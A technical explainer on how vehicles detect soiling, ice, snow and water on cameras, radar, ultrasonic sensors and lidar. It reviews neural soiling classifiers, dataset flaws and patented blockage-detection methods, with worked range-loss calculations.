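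Reordering the channels raised the recall for transparent tiles from 29% to 60%, but it also increased the share of clear tiles that the network labelled as soiled, from 0.8% to 4.4%. If those errors were spread evenly, a completely clean picture of 240 tiles would contain about 11 false alarms instead of 2. A car should therefore not start its washer when only one tile is labelled as soiled. Das used many clean pictures in training to bias the network towards the clear class, because needless washing empties the water tank.

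Giving each tile a single label also hides how much of it is dirty. Das and colleagues give the example of a tile that scores 47% clear, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. Clear has the highest score, so the tile is labelled clear even though the soiled classes add up to 53%.

TiledSoilingNet instead estimates how much of each tile's area belongs to each class, with the true shares adding up to 1. Estimating a quantity rather than choosing a label is called regression. During training, the network tries to reduce the error

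E = √[(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (tᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²],

where N is the number of tiles, and tᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ are the true and predicted shares of tile i that belong to class j. In tests, the typical error for each class was about 0.1, so an estimate of 35% opaque could easily mean anything from 25% to 45%. The team designed the decoder to run about ten times faster than one that labels every pixel.

Das and colleagues also tested ordinary classification, with one label per tile. Neither their network nor SoildNet was good at recognising transparent dirt:

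| True class of the tile | Recall, SoildNet | Recall, TiledSoilingNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 96% | 91% |
| Transparent | 60% | 58% |
| Semi-transparent | Not used | 70% |
| Opaque | 93% | 89% |

The two networks used different pictures and tile sizes, so the columns don't show which is better. SoildNet often confused transparent tiles with clear ones, so it missed the dirt. TiledSoilingNet more often labelled transparent tiles semi-transparent or opaque, which overstates the dirt but still reports it. Das and colleagues also found that their network confused opaque dirt with clouds and sun glare, which, unlike tunnel walls, are common on an open motorway.

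### Too few pictures of dirty lenses

Dirty lenses are fairly rare, so collecting data by waiting for them to occur naturally would be slow. *Let's Get Dirty*, by Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, describes putting a random pattern of dirt on the lens, driving for a while and then starting again. This is hard to do in every setting, such as cities, countryside and motorways. People then have to outline each patch of dirt by hand, and its edges are often too blurred to place exactly.

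This method also produces no clean picture of the same scene, so researchers can't measure exactly what the dirt hid. The *Desoiling Dataset* addresses this by pairing clean and soiled pictures in more than 40 video sequences, each about a minute long.

Uřičář and colleagues tried generating the dirt instead. They used CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of picture into another without needing matched pairs. It adds dirt to a clean picture, but it also alters parts of the scene that should stay the same. A second network therefore finds the dirt and produces a mask m, which is 0 where the lens is clean, 1 where the dirt is solid, and in between at the edges. The software combines the two pictures pixel by pixel:

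final picture = (1 − m) × clean picture + m × dirty picture.

The mask also serves as the label, so nobody has to outline the dirt by hand. A later version, DirtyGAN, uses another network to create the patch shapes, for example by blending two real shapes into a new one.

To test the generated pictures, the team trained the same detector on four sets and tested it on 2,000 real pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on real pictures |
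|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.4% |
| 8,000 real | 74.0% |
| 8,000 real, plus flipped and contrast-adjusted copies (16,000 in total) | 78.2% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.7% |

Pictures with generated dirt helped much more than altered copies of real pictures, so the improvement didn't come only from having more pictures. Generated pictures did poorly on their own, so they can't replace real ones. The CycleGAN method is also poorly suited to raindrops and snow, so it helps least with some of the most common winter deposits.

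### How good is 94% accuracy?

Valeo released 5,000 of its labelled pictures as part of WoodScape, a public dataset. Beránek and colleagues used them to test segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of every tile. They compared nine existing networks, whose accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 94.0%. FPNet was the most accurate, and all nine beat the 87.4% that Valeo's researchers had reported for TiledSoilingNet. Enlarging the encoder or changing the measure of error used in training made little difference.

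The comparison doesn't show that segmentation is better. TiledSoilingNet's figure comes from a much larger private collection, and Beránek and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison. They also describe its tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, which appears to be a misreading. Das and colleagues divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid of tiles and tested 187,298 tiles. If each tile had been 4 by 4 pixels, about three pictures of 1280 by 768 pixels would have supplied them all. The 94.0% is therefore measured over pixels, while the 87.4% is measured over large tiles that may each contain several classes.

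Accuracy also depends on how much of the test set is clean. About 67% of TiledSoilingNet's test tiles were clear, so a program that labelled everything clear would have scored about 67%. In the public WoodScape pictures, only 39% of the pixels are clear, so the same program would score about 39%.

Beránek and colleagues also found a flaw in how WoodScape splits its pictures into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The pictures come in short sequences, usually seven or eight frames of one scene from one camera, and frames from the same sequence appear in both sets. A network can therefore score well by memorising a scene and the dirt on the lens. They re-split the pictures into 4,503 for training and 497 for testing, keeping each sequence within one set, and used this split for all their own results.

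This leak could also affect other studies that use the public pictures. Bauer reported 98.7% accuracy on WoodScape, using 75% of the pictures for training and 25% for testing. If that split was random, it would have put near-copies in both sets.

The labels have problems too. Beránek and colleagues inspected the pictures by hand and found three kinds:

- In 685 pictures, the labels were plainly wrong, for example because the outline was cut off.
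- In another 519, the labels were ambiguous, mostly between transparent and semi-transparent.
- In about 1,375, the labels were inconsistent, with the same scene transparent in one picture and semi-transparent in another.

If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the dataset.

One expert then removed the faulty pictures from the training set in three increasingly strict stages. Accuracy stayed about the same until the strictest stage, when it fell for most of the networks. The researchers think this happened because far fewer pictures were left. They recommend the middle stage, where the networks trained faster with little loss of accuracy.

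The test labels were left uncorrected so that every network was scored against the same ones. A network can therefore lose points for correctly labelling a badly outlined patch of mud, or gain them for repeating mistakes it learned from the annotators. The 94.0% measures agreement with imperfect labels, so the network's real accuracy could be higher or lower.

### Frost, haze and unfamiliar dirt

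Several of these papers cite frost as a reason to detect soiling, but none reports a separate result for it. Uřičář and colleagues name frost as a hazard in *Let's Get Dirty*, but they worked mostly with mud, other dirt, water and detergent foam. Bauer counts ice as soiling but reports one combined score. A detector that finds mud reliably could still miss frost, because frost can begin as a thin, bright layer that lets much of the scene through. Such a layer resembles transparent soiling, the class that SoildNet and TiledSoilingNet recognised least well.

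Haze inside the windscreen is even harder to recognise, because the wipers can't reach it and it may cover the camera's whole view evenly. *An Overview of Automotive Interior Glass Light Scattering Film* (Nranian, McCallum and Kelly) examines the film that builds up on interior glass, using 35 vehicles. The film's composition and amount varied greatly, so a few samples would be a poor basis for training a detector.

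A film on the lens scatters light across the picture and reduces contrast. If a dark car has a brightness of 50 and the road behind it has a brightness of 100, their contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 50/150, or 0.33. If sunlight on the film adds 100 to both, the contrast falls to 50/350, or 0.14. Without direct sun, the same film might add very little, so a test on a cloudy day could miss it.

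Fog outside the car and a film on the glass both lower contrast, but fog affects distant objects more than near ones, while a film affects both. Software could in principle use this difference to distinguish fog from film. People can also look for the film directly. Tesla instructs service technicians to inspect the glass in front of the camera with an LED flashlight.

Newer work covers more kinds of image degradation. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied 12 artificial kinds, at five levels of severity, to ten short driving videos. The 12 include fog, falling snow, lens obstruction and defocus, but not frost or interior haze.

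Aher also tested a network that gives each video a health score from 0 to 1. Its scores tracked the severity of underexposure fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For defocus, the correlation was only 0.12. This suggests the network would also struggle to detect condensation and thin films, which soften the picture without hiding any one part of it. Clean videos scored 0.38 on average and degraded ones 0.28, so a simple cut-off would cause many errors.

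The soiling classifiers may misjudge deposits that were not in their training data, such as tree sap or road salt, because they have to choose from a fixed list of classes with no "unfamiliar" option. Results from unfamiliar cameras suggest how serious the errors could be. Ma and colleagues trained a network on one surveillance camera, and on later footage from that camera it caught 89% of tampered frames with a false alarm rate of 5%. On a second camera, it couldn't detect any tampering without exceeding that rate.

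A hand-written test for blur or fixed spots doesn't need to recognise the material on the lens, so it could catch some deposits that a network misses. It would make sense to run such tests alongside a network, but neither kind is well suited to detecting a thin, even film.

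## How do radar and ultrasonic sensors recognise snow, ice and mud?

Software has to infer a deposit on a radar or ultrasonic sensor from its effect on the signals the sensor sends and receives, because these sensors don't produce a picture in which it could look for dirt. For radar, the main problem is liquid water, which absorbs radio waves far more strongly than ice, dry snow or dust. A deposit on an ultrasonic sensor also changes how the membrane vibrates, which the sensor can measure directly.

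Many of the methods for radar appear in patents, which show how a detector can work but not which cars use it.

### How a layer on the radome shortens range

Engineers measure signal losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB leaves about half the power, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB a hundredth. The radar signal crosses the layer twice, so a layer that weakens it by 5 dB each way weakens it by 10 dB in total.

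Range falls less steeply than power. The signal spreads out on the way to an object and the echo spreads out on the way back, so the power received falls with the fourth power of the distance. A two-way loss of L decibels therefore multiplies the maximum range by

10^(−L/40).

If a radar normally detects a car 200 m away, a two-way loss of 10 dB cuts that range to about 112 m, and 20 dB cuts it to about 63 m. A loss of 12 dB halves the range for every kind of object. This matters most for pedestrians, whose weak echoes already limit the range. A radar that normally detects a pedestrian at 80 m and a car at 200 m would then detect them only at 40 m and 100 m.

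Hassen (2006), in *Indicators for the Signal Degradation and Optimization of Automotive Radar Sensors*, measured the effect of water at 76.5 GHz in doctoral research at the car-parts maker Bosch. Hassen stacked sheets of wet tissue paper, each holding a film of water about 0.05 mm thick, on a radome between two antennas. The water weakened the signal by about 30 dB per millimetre in one direction. Ehrnsperger, Siart and colleagues (2019), in *Signal degradation through sediments on safety-critical radar sensors*, calculated similar losses at 77 GHz, with 14.8 dB for the first 0.4 mm and 28.4 dB for each further millimetre. The loss per millimetre is higher in the first 0.4 mm because the surface of the water also reflects part of the signal.

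Ice affects radar much less than liquid water does, because its molecules are held in a rigid lattice and can't turn back and forth with the radio wave. Hassen cites an earlier measurement of a 2 dB loss through 0.5 mm of ice, and *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) lists an ice cover as having no impact. Ehrnsperger and colleagues warn, however, that an uneven layer of ice can distort the beam, and that meltwater does far more harm than the ice did. A radar could therefore work normally behind a frozen emblem, then lose most of its range as the car warms up.

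Dry snow, a mixture of ice and air, is almost transparent to radar. Snow absorbs more of the signal as its liquid water content rises. Ehrnsperger and colleagues give no figure for the loss from wet snow at 77 GHz, because the formula they use applies only up to 37 GHz, but they call a covering of snow centimetres thick a serious limitation. As a rough comparison, one centimetre of snow with 3% liquid water by volume holds as much liquid water as a film 0.3 mm thick, though the loss would differ because water scattered among ice grains absorbs differently from a continuous film.

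Mud's effect on radar also depends on its water content. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025), researchers from Halmstad University and Volvo Cars spread standard test dust on a plastic plate, first dry and then mixed with water. Dry dust weakened the radar signal by at most 3 dB. Wet mud made from fine dust weakened it by 10 to 13 dB in the mud's wetter parts, and mud made from coarse dust weakened it by more than 20 dB where the mud was thickest. After the fine mud had dried, one area still weakened the signal by up to 3 dB, probably because it had kept some moisture.

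Applying the range formula to these losses gives the following:

| Layer on the radome | One-way loss | Range left out of 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ice, 0.5 mm | 2 dB | 159 m |
| Dry dust, worst spot | 3 dB | 142 m |
| Wet mud from fine dust | 10 to 13 dB | 45 to 63 m |
| Water, 0.4 mm (calculated) | 14.8 dB | 36 m |
| Wet mud from coarse dust, thickest part | Over 20 dB | Under 20 m |

The ranges apply to a layer that covers the whole antenna and causes the same loss everywhere. The plate in the mud tests lay flat, which kept the water and mud in place. Much of both would run off an upright emblem.

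Hassen's road test suggests that the formula works in practice. A car with a Bosch radar drove slowly towards a metal reflector from more than 500 m away, with and without water spraying onto the radome. A water film about 0.23 mm thick absorbed about 90% of the power passing through it and cut the range to less than 30% of normal. The formula gives 32% for a 90% loss in each direction.

A deposit can also deflect the signal. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, a layer of water can focus the beam like a lens. The radar may then detect a car but place it at the wrong angle.

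### Few echoes can mean two things

The simplest test for a covered radar is to count its echoes. A radar behind wet snow still sends its object lists on time, but they contain fewer objects or none, so the message timeouts that reveal a disconnected radar don't detect the blockage.

A clean radar may also detect nothing. Farmer (2024), in *Apparatus and Method for Detecting and Correcting for Blockage*, a patent held by the supplier Magna Electronics, gives the examples of a desert, a causeway across water, a large empty car park and a wide area covered in snow. The snow-covered area is probably the hardest case, because the weather that leaves the landscape without echoes also packs snow onto the emblem.

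A detector that assumes the sensor is blocked whenever it receives few or no echoes will raise false alarms on empty roads. The methods below either look for very faint echoes or measure something that doesn't depend on the road.

### Signals that return from the layer itself

Many car radars have separate antennas for sending and receiving. Because these sit side by side, a little of the transmitted signal leaks directly from one to the other. A deposit in front of them reflects extra signal, which can strengthen or partly cancel the leakage.

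In a patent granted in 2003, Nebiyeloul-Kifle and Woodington, in *Automotive side object detection sensor blockage detection system and related techniques*, use this effect to check a radar that watches the area beside the car with seven beams. The method has four steps:

1. The radar measures the leakage in each beam, using only signals that come from within about a metre and show no movement relative to the car.
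2. Software compares the measurement with stored curves for snow, dirt, a mixture of the two, and a clean sensor.
3. It flags the beam if the leakage matches one of the curves for a deposit, or if it differs from the expected level by more than a set amount, such as 2 dB.
4. It reports an obstruction if at least five beams in a row raise a flag and the same thing happens in the next sweep.

The stored curves let the software recognise a deposit even if the leakage never crosses the 2 dB limit. The repeats in step 4 reduce false alarms. The software also records the distance to whatever caused each flag and cancels the alarm if that distance changes, because mud on a bumper moves with the car, unlike a passing vehicle.

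One sweep takes about 50 milliseconds, so the method could report an obstruction in about a tenth of a second. It works as well in a desert as in a city, because it uses only echoes from within a metre of the radar. In principle it could also check the radar before the car sets off, though a garage wall close to the bumper might look like a deposit until the car moved.

With this method, mud that affects only three or four of the seven beams would not raise an alarm. The software would detect a material with no stored curve only if it changed the leakage by at least 2 dB. The expected level also drifts with temperature, so Nebiyeloul-Kifle and Woodington correct for it with a sensor in the radar.

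Hassen's thesis describes a related test for water. A water film reflects more of the radar signal as it thickens, up to about half the power at 0.23 mm. The reflection re-enters the radar and shifts the operating point of the mixer, the component that compares the outgoing and incoming signals. Software corrects the measured shift for temperature and the radar oscillator's voltage, then uses it to estimate how much signal gets through the film and how much range is left. A range estimate is more useful than a simple "blocked" or "clear" because a car could slow down to suit a shorter range.

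The estimate works only for thin films, because the reflection levels off as the film approaches 0.23 mm, and a single reading can then correspond to more than one thickness. The test would also miss deposits that absorb the signal without reflecting much of it, since a reflection of less than a tenth of the outgoing power barely moves the mixer's operating point. In the experiments, the radome stood square to the beam so that the reflection returned to the antenna, but a sloping emblem could send it elsewhere.

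### Stationary objects and the car's own speed

A moving car can check its radar against stationary objects such as fences, trees and kerbs, because it can calculate how fast each should be approaching. Millar and Insana (2018) describe this method in *System and method for detecting blockage in an automotive radar*, a patent held by Valeo, the supplier that developed the camera networks for detecting soiling.

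Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s. A post straight ahead approaches at 20 m/s, while a post at 60 degrees to the direction of travel approaches at only 10 m/s. For any stationary object,

approach speed ÷ car's speed = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the object and the direction of travel. The Doppler effect gives the approach speed, so the radar can calculate the angle without using its antennas to measure direction.

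It then measures the angle a second way, by comparing when the echo reaches each of two receiving antennas. Software plots one measurement against the other. If the radar is clean, the points from stationary objects fall along a narrow curve, which Millar and Insana call a clutter ridge (in radar, "clutter" means echoes from the surroundings). If mud weakens the echoes, random noise starts to dominate the second measurement and the ridge spreads out.

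The software checks whether the ridge is strong enough, narrow enough and stable over time. If the ridge passes all three tests, the software reports the radar as clear. If it passes only one or two, the software reports a partial obstruction, and if it fails all three, a full one. Because each part of the ridge corresponds to a direction, the software can report which part of the radar's view has deteriorated. A car could then, for example, ignore the view to the rear but keep using the view ahead.

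The method works on roads with little around them because it uses almost every echo above the noise, however weak, including those from grass, kerbs and cracks in the road. Earlier methods relied on statistics from passing vehicles, which Millar and Insana say can take several minutes to collect. Their method needs about 1 to 15 seconds of driving, preferably less than 10.

Part of that time goes into averaging. In one version, each new reading makes up 1% of the updated average and the previous average makes up the other 99%. If the radar updated the plot 20 times a second, new readings would account for 63% of the average after 5 seconds and 95% after 15. Faster averaging would detect sudden slush sooner, but it would also let a burst of rain or a passing lorry distort the ridge.

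This test can't run while the car is parked, because nothing outside is approaching. It also can't run while the car is moving too slowly or turning too sharply. The shape of the ridge depends on the bumper and how the radar sits behind it, so engineers have to set the limits separately for each car model.

### Searching for faint echoes

Another approach is to assume that the radar may be blocked until it detects something. *Apparatus and Method for Detecting Blockage of an Automotive Radar Sensor* (2018), a patent application, describes software that averages several range-Doppler maps, which are grids that sort echoes by distance and speed. Averaging tends to even out random noise, but a real object leaves a patch, or "blob". The software treats any blob as proof that the radar is clear.

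Farmer's patent extends this idea with three tests for a 24 GHz radar:

- The first looks for a single strong echo, such as one from a passing car or a lamp post.
- The second averages many sweeps to find a weak echo that stays at the same distance, such as one from a concrete barrier running alongside the road.
- The third adds up the signal over a whole band of distances and checks whether the total changes from sweep to sweep, as it might in rolling hills with no distinct objects.

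Averaging sweeps makes a weak, steady echo easier to detect because random noise partly cancels out. Averaging 100 sweeps cuts the noise to about a tenth, so an echo half as strong as the noise in one sweep would be about five times as strong as the noise that remains.

The radar makes about 12 sweeps a second. If all three tests find nothing in 100 sweeps, or about 8 seconds, the software declares the radar blocked. It declares the radar clear after two sweeps with an echo. Each new state lasts at least about 30 seconds to stop the warning from flickering, so a driver who wipes the bumper straight after a warning may have to wait for it to disappear.

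At 30 m/s, a car covers 250 m in those 8 seconds, so a longer causeway could still cause a false alarm if the water and road surface returned nothing that showed up in the averages. Farmer acknowledges that an absence of echoes doesn't prove that a radar is blocked, but the software eventually has to decide whether it is.

A more serious weakness is that a nearby object can make a badly blocked radar appear unblocked. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so a signpost 5 m away returns about 48 dB more power than the same post at 80 m. A radar that can normally detect the post at up to 80 m would still detect it at 5 m through a layer that weakened the echo by 40 dB in total, even though that layer would cut a 200 m range to 20 m. The three tests reduce false alarms in the desert, but they may miss many partial obstructions in a busy street.

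A radar could detect such a loss by comparing an echo's strength with its expected strength. *Apparatus and Method for Detecting Radar Sensor Blockage Using Machine Learning* (Fetterman, Ru and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier patent application that does this. The radar estimates an object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, and compares it with the value expected for that kind of object. If a car should have a cross-section of 10 m² but appears to have 1 m², the signal may have lost 10 dB. One car is weak evidence, because its cross-section varies with its size, its shape and the radar's viewing angle. The method also needs an object to measure, so it doesn't solve the empty-road problem.

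Fetterman and colleagues use machine learning instead. Engineers record detections from radars they know are clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. They compare how each statistic is distributed in the three groups and keep the ones that separate the groups best. A classifier, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, learns to recognise the radar's condition from these statistics. It can combine clues that would be inconclusive separately, such as fewer detections and weaker ones. But if the training data include clear radars only on ordinary roads, the classifier may mistake a clear radar in a desert for one blocked by mud.

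### Measuring the background

*Millimeter Wave Radar Occlusion Detection Based on Spectral Estimation* (Wang, Long and Gong, 2024) describes a method that removes obvious objects from the radar data before looking for an obstruction. A covered radar receives less of the weak background signal from the road and its surroundings, and that signal varies less than the number of cars in view.

Their radar has three transmitting and four receiving antennas, which give 12 channels. The software sorts the signal in each channel into a grid by distance and speed, then adds the 12 grids together. It sets a cell to zero if its power is more than four times the average of its neighbours, because the cell probably contains a car, pedestrian or guardrail. It then adds up the remaining background over a chosen band of distances and finds the speed at which this background is strongest. A value above 40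 dB on the researchers' scale counts as normal, 25 to 40 dB as a slight obstruction and less than 25 dB as a severe one. These values measure the strength of the background, not losses like those in the earlier table.

A parked car and a moving one produce different backgrounds, so the software uses a separate threshold for each. It also counts how often the value falls below the threshold during a set period, so that someone walking past the bumper doesn't trigger an alarm.

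Wang and colleagues tested coverings of soil, water, ice and wet tissue on a car. Soil weakened the background least and thick layers of wet tissue weakened it most. A bag of ice had a similar effect to a bag of water, which seems to contradict the low losses for ice in other work. The bag of ice was probably much thicker than 0.5 mm, and any melting would have made the ice wet.

For the alarm test, the researchers recorded about 8,900 frames with the radar uncovered, then added one, two and three layers of wet tissue. More than 70% of the alarm decisions were correct with a 10-second counting period, and more than 90% were correct with a 100-second period. Neither setting produced a false alarm.

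The true performance could be better or worse than these figures. The alarms became less reliable after about five minutes with one layer of tissue and ten minutes with three, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the tissue was drying out. Hassen found that dry tissue weakens the signal by only about 1 dB per millimetre, so some of the obstructions counted as missed may no longer have been blocking much. On the other hand, the alarm test used only wet tissue and did not include a desert or a causeway. The background was much stronger in an underground car park than on a road, so it does depend on the surroundings. An open snowfield could reduce it below the threshold even when the radar is clean.

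### What each method costs in time

| Method | What it uses on an empty road | Time to report an obstruction | Can it check a parked car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage between antennas | Signals from within a metre | About 0.1 s at best | In principle |
| Clutter ridge | Grass, kerbs, cracks in the road | About 1 to 15 s of driving | No |
| Farmer's three tests | Averages that bring out faint echoes | About 8 s | Yes, if something nearby reflects |
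| Background power | What remains after removing objects | 10 s (over 70% correct) or 100 s (over 90%) | Yes, with a separate threshold |

Only the last row contains measured accuracy. The other times are design values from patents, so the table doesn't show which method is best.

At 30 m/s, a car covers 300 m in 10 seconds and 3 km in 100 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for snow that builds up over half an hour, but it is much too long if a lorry throws slush over the emblem while the car is using its radar to follow the vehicle ahead. A carmaker could combine a fast leakage test with a slower test of the echoes, and give more weight to the slower one when the leakage has changed only slightly.

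### How a deposit changes an ultrasonic sensor's vibration

The empty-road problem also affects ultrasonic sensors, which normally receive no echoes in an open car park. But an ultrasonic sensor can test itself without echoes, because its electronics can measure the frequency and length of the ring-down after each pulse. The ring-down normally lasts about a millisecond.

The membrane behaves much like a weight on a spring. Its natural, or resonant, frequency is

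f = (1/2π) √(k/m),

where k is its stiffness and m is the mass that moves. Parking sensors typically work at about 40 to 60 kHz. If mud adds 5% to the moving mass of a 50 kHz sensor, the frequency falls to about 48.8 kHz. The moving part weighs less than a gram, so a small dab is enough. Hard ice adds mass too, but it can also stiffen the membrane, which raises the frequency. The software therefore has to check for a shift in either direction. It also has to allow for temperature, which changes the stiffness of a clean membrane.

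The length of the ring-down shows how quickly the membrane loses energy. The time it takes for the vibration to shrink by a factor A is

t = Q ln(A) / (πf),

where Q is higher the less energy the membrane loses in each cycle. With a Q of 20 and a frequency of 50 kHz, the vibration falls to a thousandth of its original size in 0.88 milliseconds. Wet mud absorbs energy. If it halves Q, the ring-down lasts only 0.44 milliseconds. A layer of ice that adds mass but absorbs little energy can make it last longer instead, and the sensor then can't detect objects as close to the bumper as before.

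The electronics can also measure the sensor's voltage or current while it sends a pulse. The ratio of voltage to current, called impedance, depends partly on how freely the membrane can move, so a deposit changes it slightly, though much less than a wiring fault does.

The membrane's ring-down and the circuit's voltage help to distinguish mud from an open circuit, where a wire has broken or come loose. Behind mud, the membrane still vibrates, but its frequency or ring-down is slightly wrong. With an open circuit, the pulse never reaches the membrane, so there is no mechanical ring-down. The driving circuit may ring briefly at its own frequency, and the voltage moves outside its normal range because the circuit has lost its load. A short circuit also stops the ring-down, but it pulls the voltage close to zero.

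| Condition | Ring-down | Resonant frequency | Voltage during the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | About 0.9 ms | 50 kHz | Normal |
| Wet mud on the membrane | Usually shorter | Usually lower | Slightly changed |
| Ice frozen to the membrane | Shorter or longer | Lower or higher | Slightly changed |
| Open circuit | No mechanical ring-down | None to measure | Outside the normal range |
| Short circuit | No mechanical ring-down | None to measure | Near zero |

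The entries follow from the mechanics of a simple membrane with the values above. A carmaker would have to measure real sensors with real mud and ice on them to decide how large a shift should trigger a warning.

These tests can miss a deposit that doesn't touch the membrane. If a 2 mm shell of ice forms across the sensor with a small air gap behind it, the membrane can still vibrate almost normally, so the ring-down, frequency and voltage all look fine. But the standard formula for sound passing through a thin plate gives a loss of more than 50 dB at 50 kHz, so almost no sound gets out. Dry, fluffy snow can cause a similar problem, because it absorbs sound but weighs very little.

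### Near echoes and neighbouring sensors

A lump of snow sticking out in front of the bumper can produce its own echo. If the lump is 20 cm from the sensor, the echo returns after about 1.2 milliseconds, just after the ring-down ends. When the car drives off, the distance to a wall or another car changes, but the echo from the lump stays the same, which distinguishes it from them. Camera software finds mud on a lens in the same way. Neither test works when the car is parked.

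A tow bar or bicycle rack also produces a constant near echo. The software can store that echo as part of the car and ignore it, but it might then miss snow at the same distance. The ice shell described above wouldn't produce a usable echo, because sound crosses the few-millimetre gap and returns long before the ring-down ends.

A neighbouring sensor can help detect blockages that these tests miss. One sensor sends a pulse while the other only receives, so the receiving sensor has no ring-down of its own to mask the sound. If the two are 50 cm apart, sound travelling straight along the bumper arrives after about 1.5 milliseconds, and sound bouncing off the road arrives a little later. If neither arrives, something is probably covering one of the sensors, even if both have a normal ring-down.

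A third sensor can help show which sensor has the problem. Suppose sensors A, B and C sit in a row. If B receives pulses from C but not from A, B can evidently receive, so the problem is probably at A. The discs point away from the car and send little sound sideways, so the signal can be weak and the result less certain. Snow on the ground weakens the signal further by absorbing sound that travels via the road.

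Noise can also disrupt this test. A lorry's air brakes produce ultrasound that can mask a pulse, so the sensor should briefly measure the background noise before sending one and discard the test result if the noise is loud.

If wet snow covers the whole bumper, every pair of sensors can fail at once, as they would if they lost a shared power supply. A car that also checks the ring-down can tell the two apart, because sensors still vibrate under snow but not without power. If they are vibrating, the car can ask the driver to clear the bumper instead of going to a garage.

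## How does a lidar recognise dirt on its window?

Dirt on a lidar's window reflects part of each laser pulse straight back, long before any echo could return from the road. A lidar can use this early reflection to detect the dirt. Other methods use the amount of daylight that gets through the window, the way light travels inside the glass, or the points missing from the point cloud. Several of these methods come from patents, so a given lidar may not use them.

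### What a dirty window does to a pulse

Mud absorbs part of the outgoing pulse and scatters much of the rest. A smooth film of water lets most of the light through, but separate drops bend the beam off its path. The tiny drops in dew and the crystals in frost scatter the light in all directions. Clear ice absorbs little light, but it bends the beam if its surface is uneven.

How much light a film of water on the window absorbs also depends on the laser's wavelength. Water hardly absorbs light at 905 nanometres, which many car lidars use. At 1,550 nanometres, which some others use, a film 0.1 mm thick absorbs about a tenth of the light each time it passes through.

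*Blockage Detection & Weather Detection System with LIDAR Sensor* (Terefe, 2020), a patent application from the supplier Continental, lists further effects of dirt. Dirt makes distance measurements less accurate and can create a halo of false returns around real objects. It can also scatter laser light into the glass, which carries the light sideways to the receiver, leaving the receiver unable to detect nearby objects.

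A simple rule gives the loss of range. If the window passes a share T of the light in one direction, only T² survives both crossings. As with a weakened laser, range falls with the square root of the returning light, so

dirty range = T × clean range.

A window that passes 70% of the light therefore cuts a range of 150 m to about 105 m.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **The object fills the beam.** For an object much smaller than the beam, the returning light falls with the fourth power of the distance, and the same window would leave about 125 m of a 150 m range.
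- **Both crossings lose the same share.** A patch of mud that covers only the outgoing beam costs less range.
- **The air is clear, and the receiver needs as much light as before.** In bright sun, dirt also dims the background light that the echo has to stand out from, so the real loss may be slightly smaller.
- **The dirt only weakens the beam.** A drop that bends the beam can make the lidar miss an object at any distance.

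### The reflection from the window

In the patent *Dirt detector on a LIDAR sensor window* (2023), a light detector beside the laser times each reflection, and software reports dirt if one returns sooner than a set limit. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a reflection from a window 5 cm in front of the laser returns after a third of a nanosecond, while one from an object 1 m away takes almost seven nanoseconds.

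Clean glass reflects some light too, about 4% at each uncoated surface. The patent therefore describes an extra condition for detecting dirt, which is that the reflection must be brighter than a minimum. The angle of the scanning mirror shows which part of the window the pulse hit, so the car can clean only that part.

A brightness limit can miss some deposits. A smooth water film on uncoated glass makes the reflection weaker, because less light reflects where glass meets water than where glass meets air. A very dark layer may absorb the pulse without reflecting much of it.

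The same patent describes another test that could detect a dark layer. When an object such as a car crosses the lidar's view, pulses hit it through different parts of the window. If one echo is much dimmer than the average, the part of the window its pulse passed through is probably dirty. This test measures the loss of light directly, but it needs a suitable object, and a black tyre could also return a dim echo.

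Terefe uses the light that dirt scatters into the glass. A partition keeps this light away from the main receiver, and a separate photodiode (a small light sensor) collects it through a pinhole. The main sign of dirt is a strong pulse from less than 50 cm away. The pinhole makes the photodiode much less sensitive to distant objects. The software also checks the main receiver, and if that has detected nothing, the pulse is more likely to come from dirt than from something close to the bumper.

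### A beam inside the glass

A lidar could also send a separate beam through the inside of its window to check for dirt. Light stays inside the glass if it meets the surface at more than the critical angle θ, measured from the perpendicular:

sin θ = n(outside) / n(glass),

where n is the refractive index, a measure of how strongly a material bends light. For ordinary glass with an index of 1.5, the critical angle is about 42° against air, 61° against ice and 62° against water. A beam that meets the surface at 50° therefore stays inside where the glass is dry and escapes where water or ice touches it. A detector at the far end measures how much light is left.

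The beam bounces many times, so a few drops can have a large effect. If drops cover 20% of the outside face and the beam bounces off it ten times, only about 11% of the light reaches the detector.

Many automatic windscreen wipers use this principle to detect rain. *Detektion und Klassifizierung unterschiedlicher Bedeckungen auf Abschlussscheiben von LiDAR-Sensoren*, a German dissertation on detecting and classifying deposits on lidar windows, lists rain sensors among its keywords.

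The method doesn't need daylight, movement or an object to measure, so it could check a parked car at night. But it can miss dry dust and frost, which touch the glass at only a few points, with air in between, so most of the beam stays inside. It can also raise an alarm over a smooth film of water that barely shortens the lidar's range.

Condensation on the inside of the window lets the beam escape too, and a washer can't remove it. According to Possenti and colleagues, moisture can get in when salt and humidity corrode the seals of a sensor's housing.

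### Less daylight from one direction

Between sending a pulse and receiving its echo, a lidar picks up daylight, which appears as noise. *Method and Device for Identifying Contamination on a Protective Screen* (2023), a patent application, describes a method that divides the lidar's view into sectors and compares their noise. If one sector is much less noisy than the rest, dirt may be blocking the light there.

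A shaded wall can have the same effect, so the application also describes comparing two measurements of the same sector, taken at different receiver sensitivities, for example a tenth of a second apart. The noise rises with the sensitivity if daylight is getting in, but barely changes if dirt is blocking the light.

If the receiver doubles its sensitivity, the noise might rise from 100 to 200 units in a sunny sector and from 40 to 80 in a shaded one, but stay near 5 in a blocked one, where it comes mostly from the receiver's own electronics. This test would miss a film that passed 70% of the light, because the noise in the sunny sector would still double, from 70 to 140. The comparison between sectors might detect the film if it covered only some of them, but not if it covered the whole window evenly.

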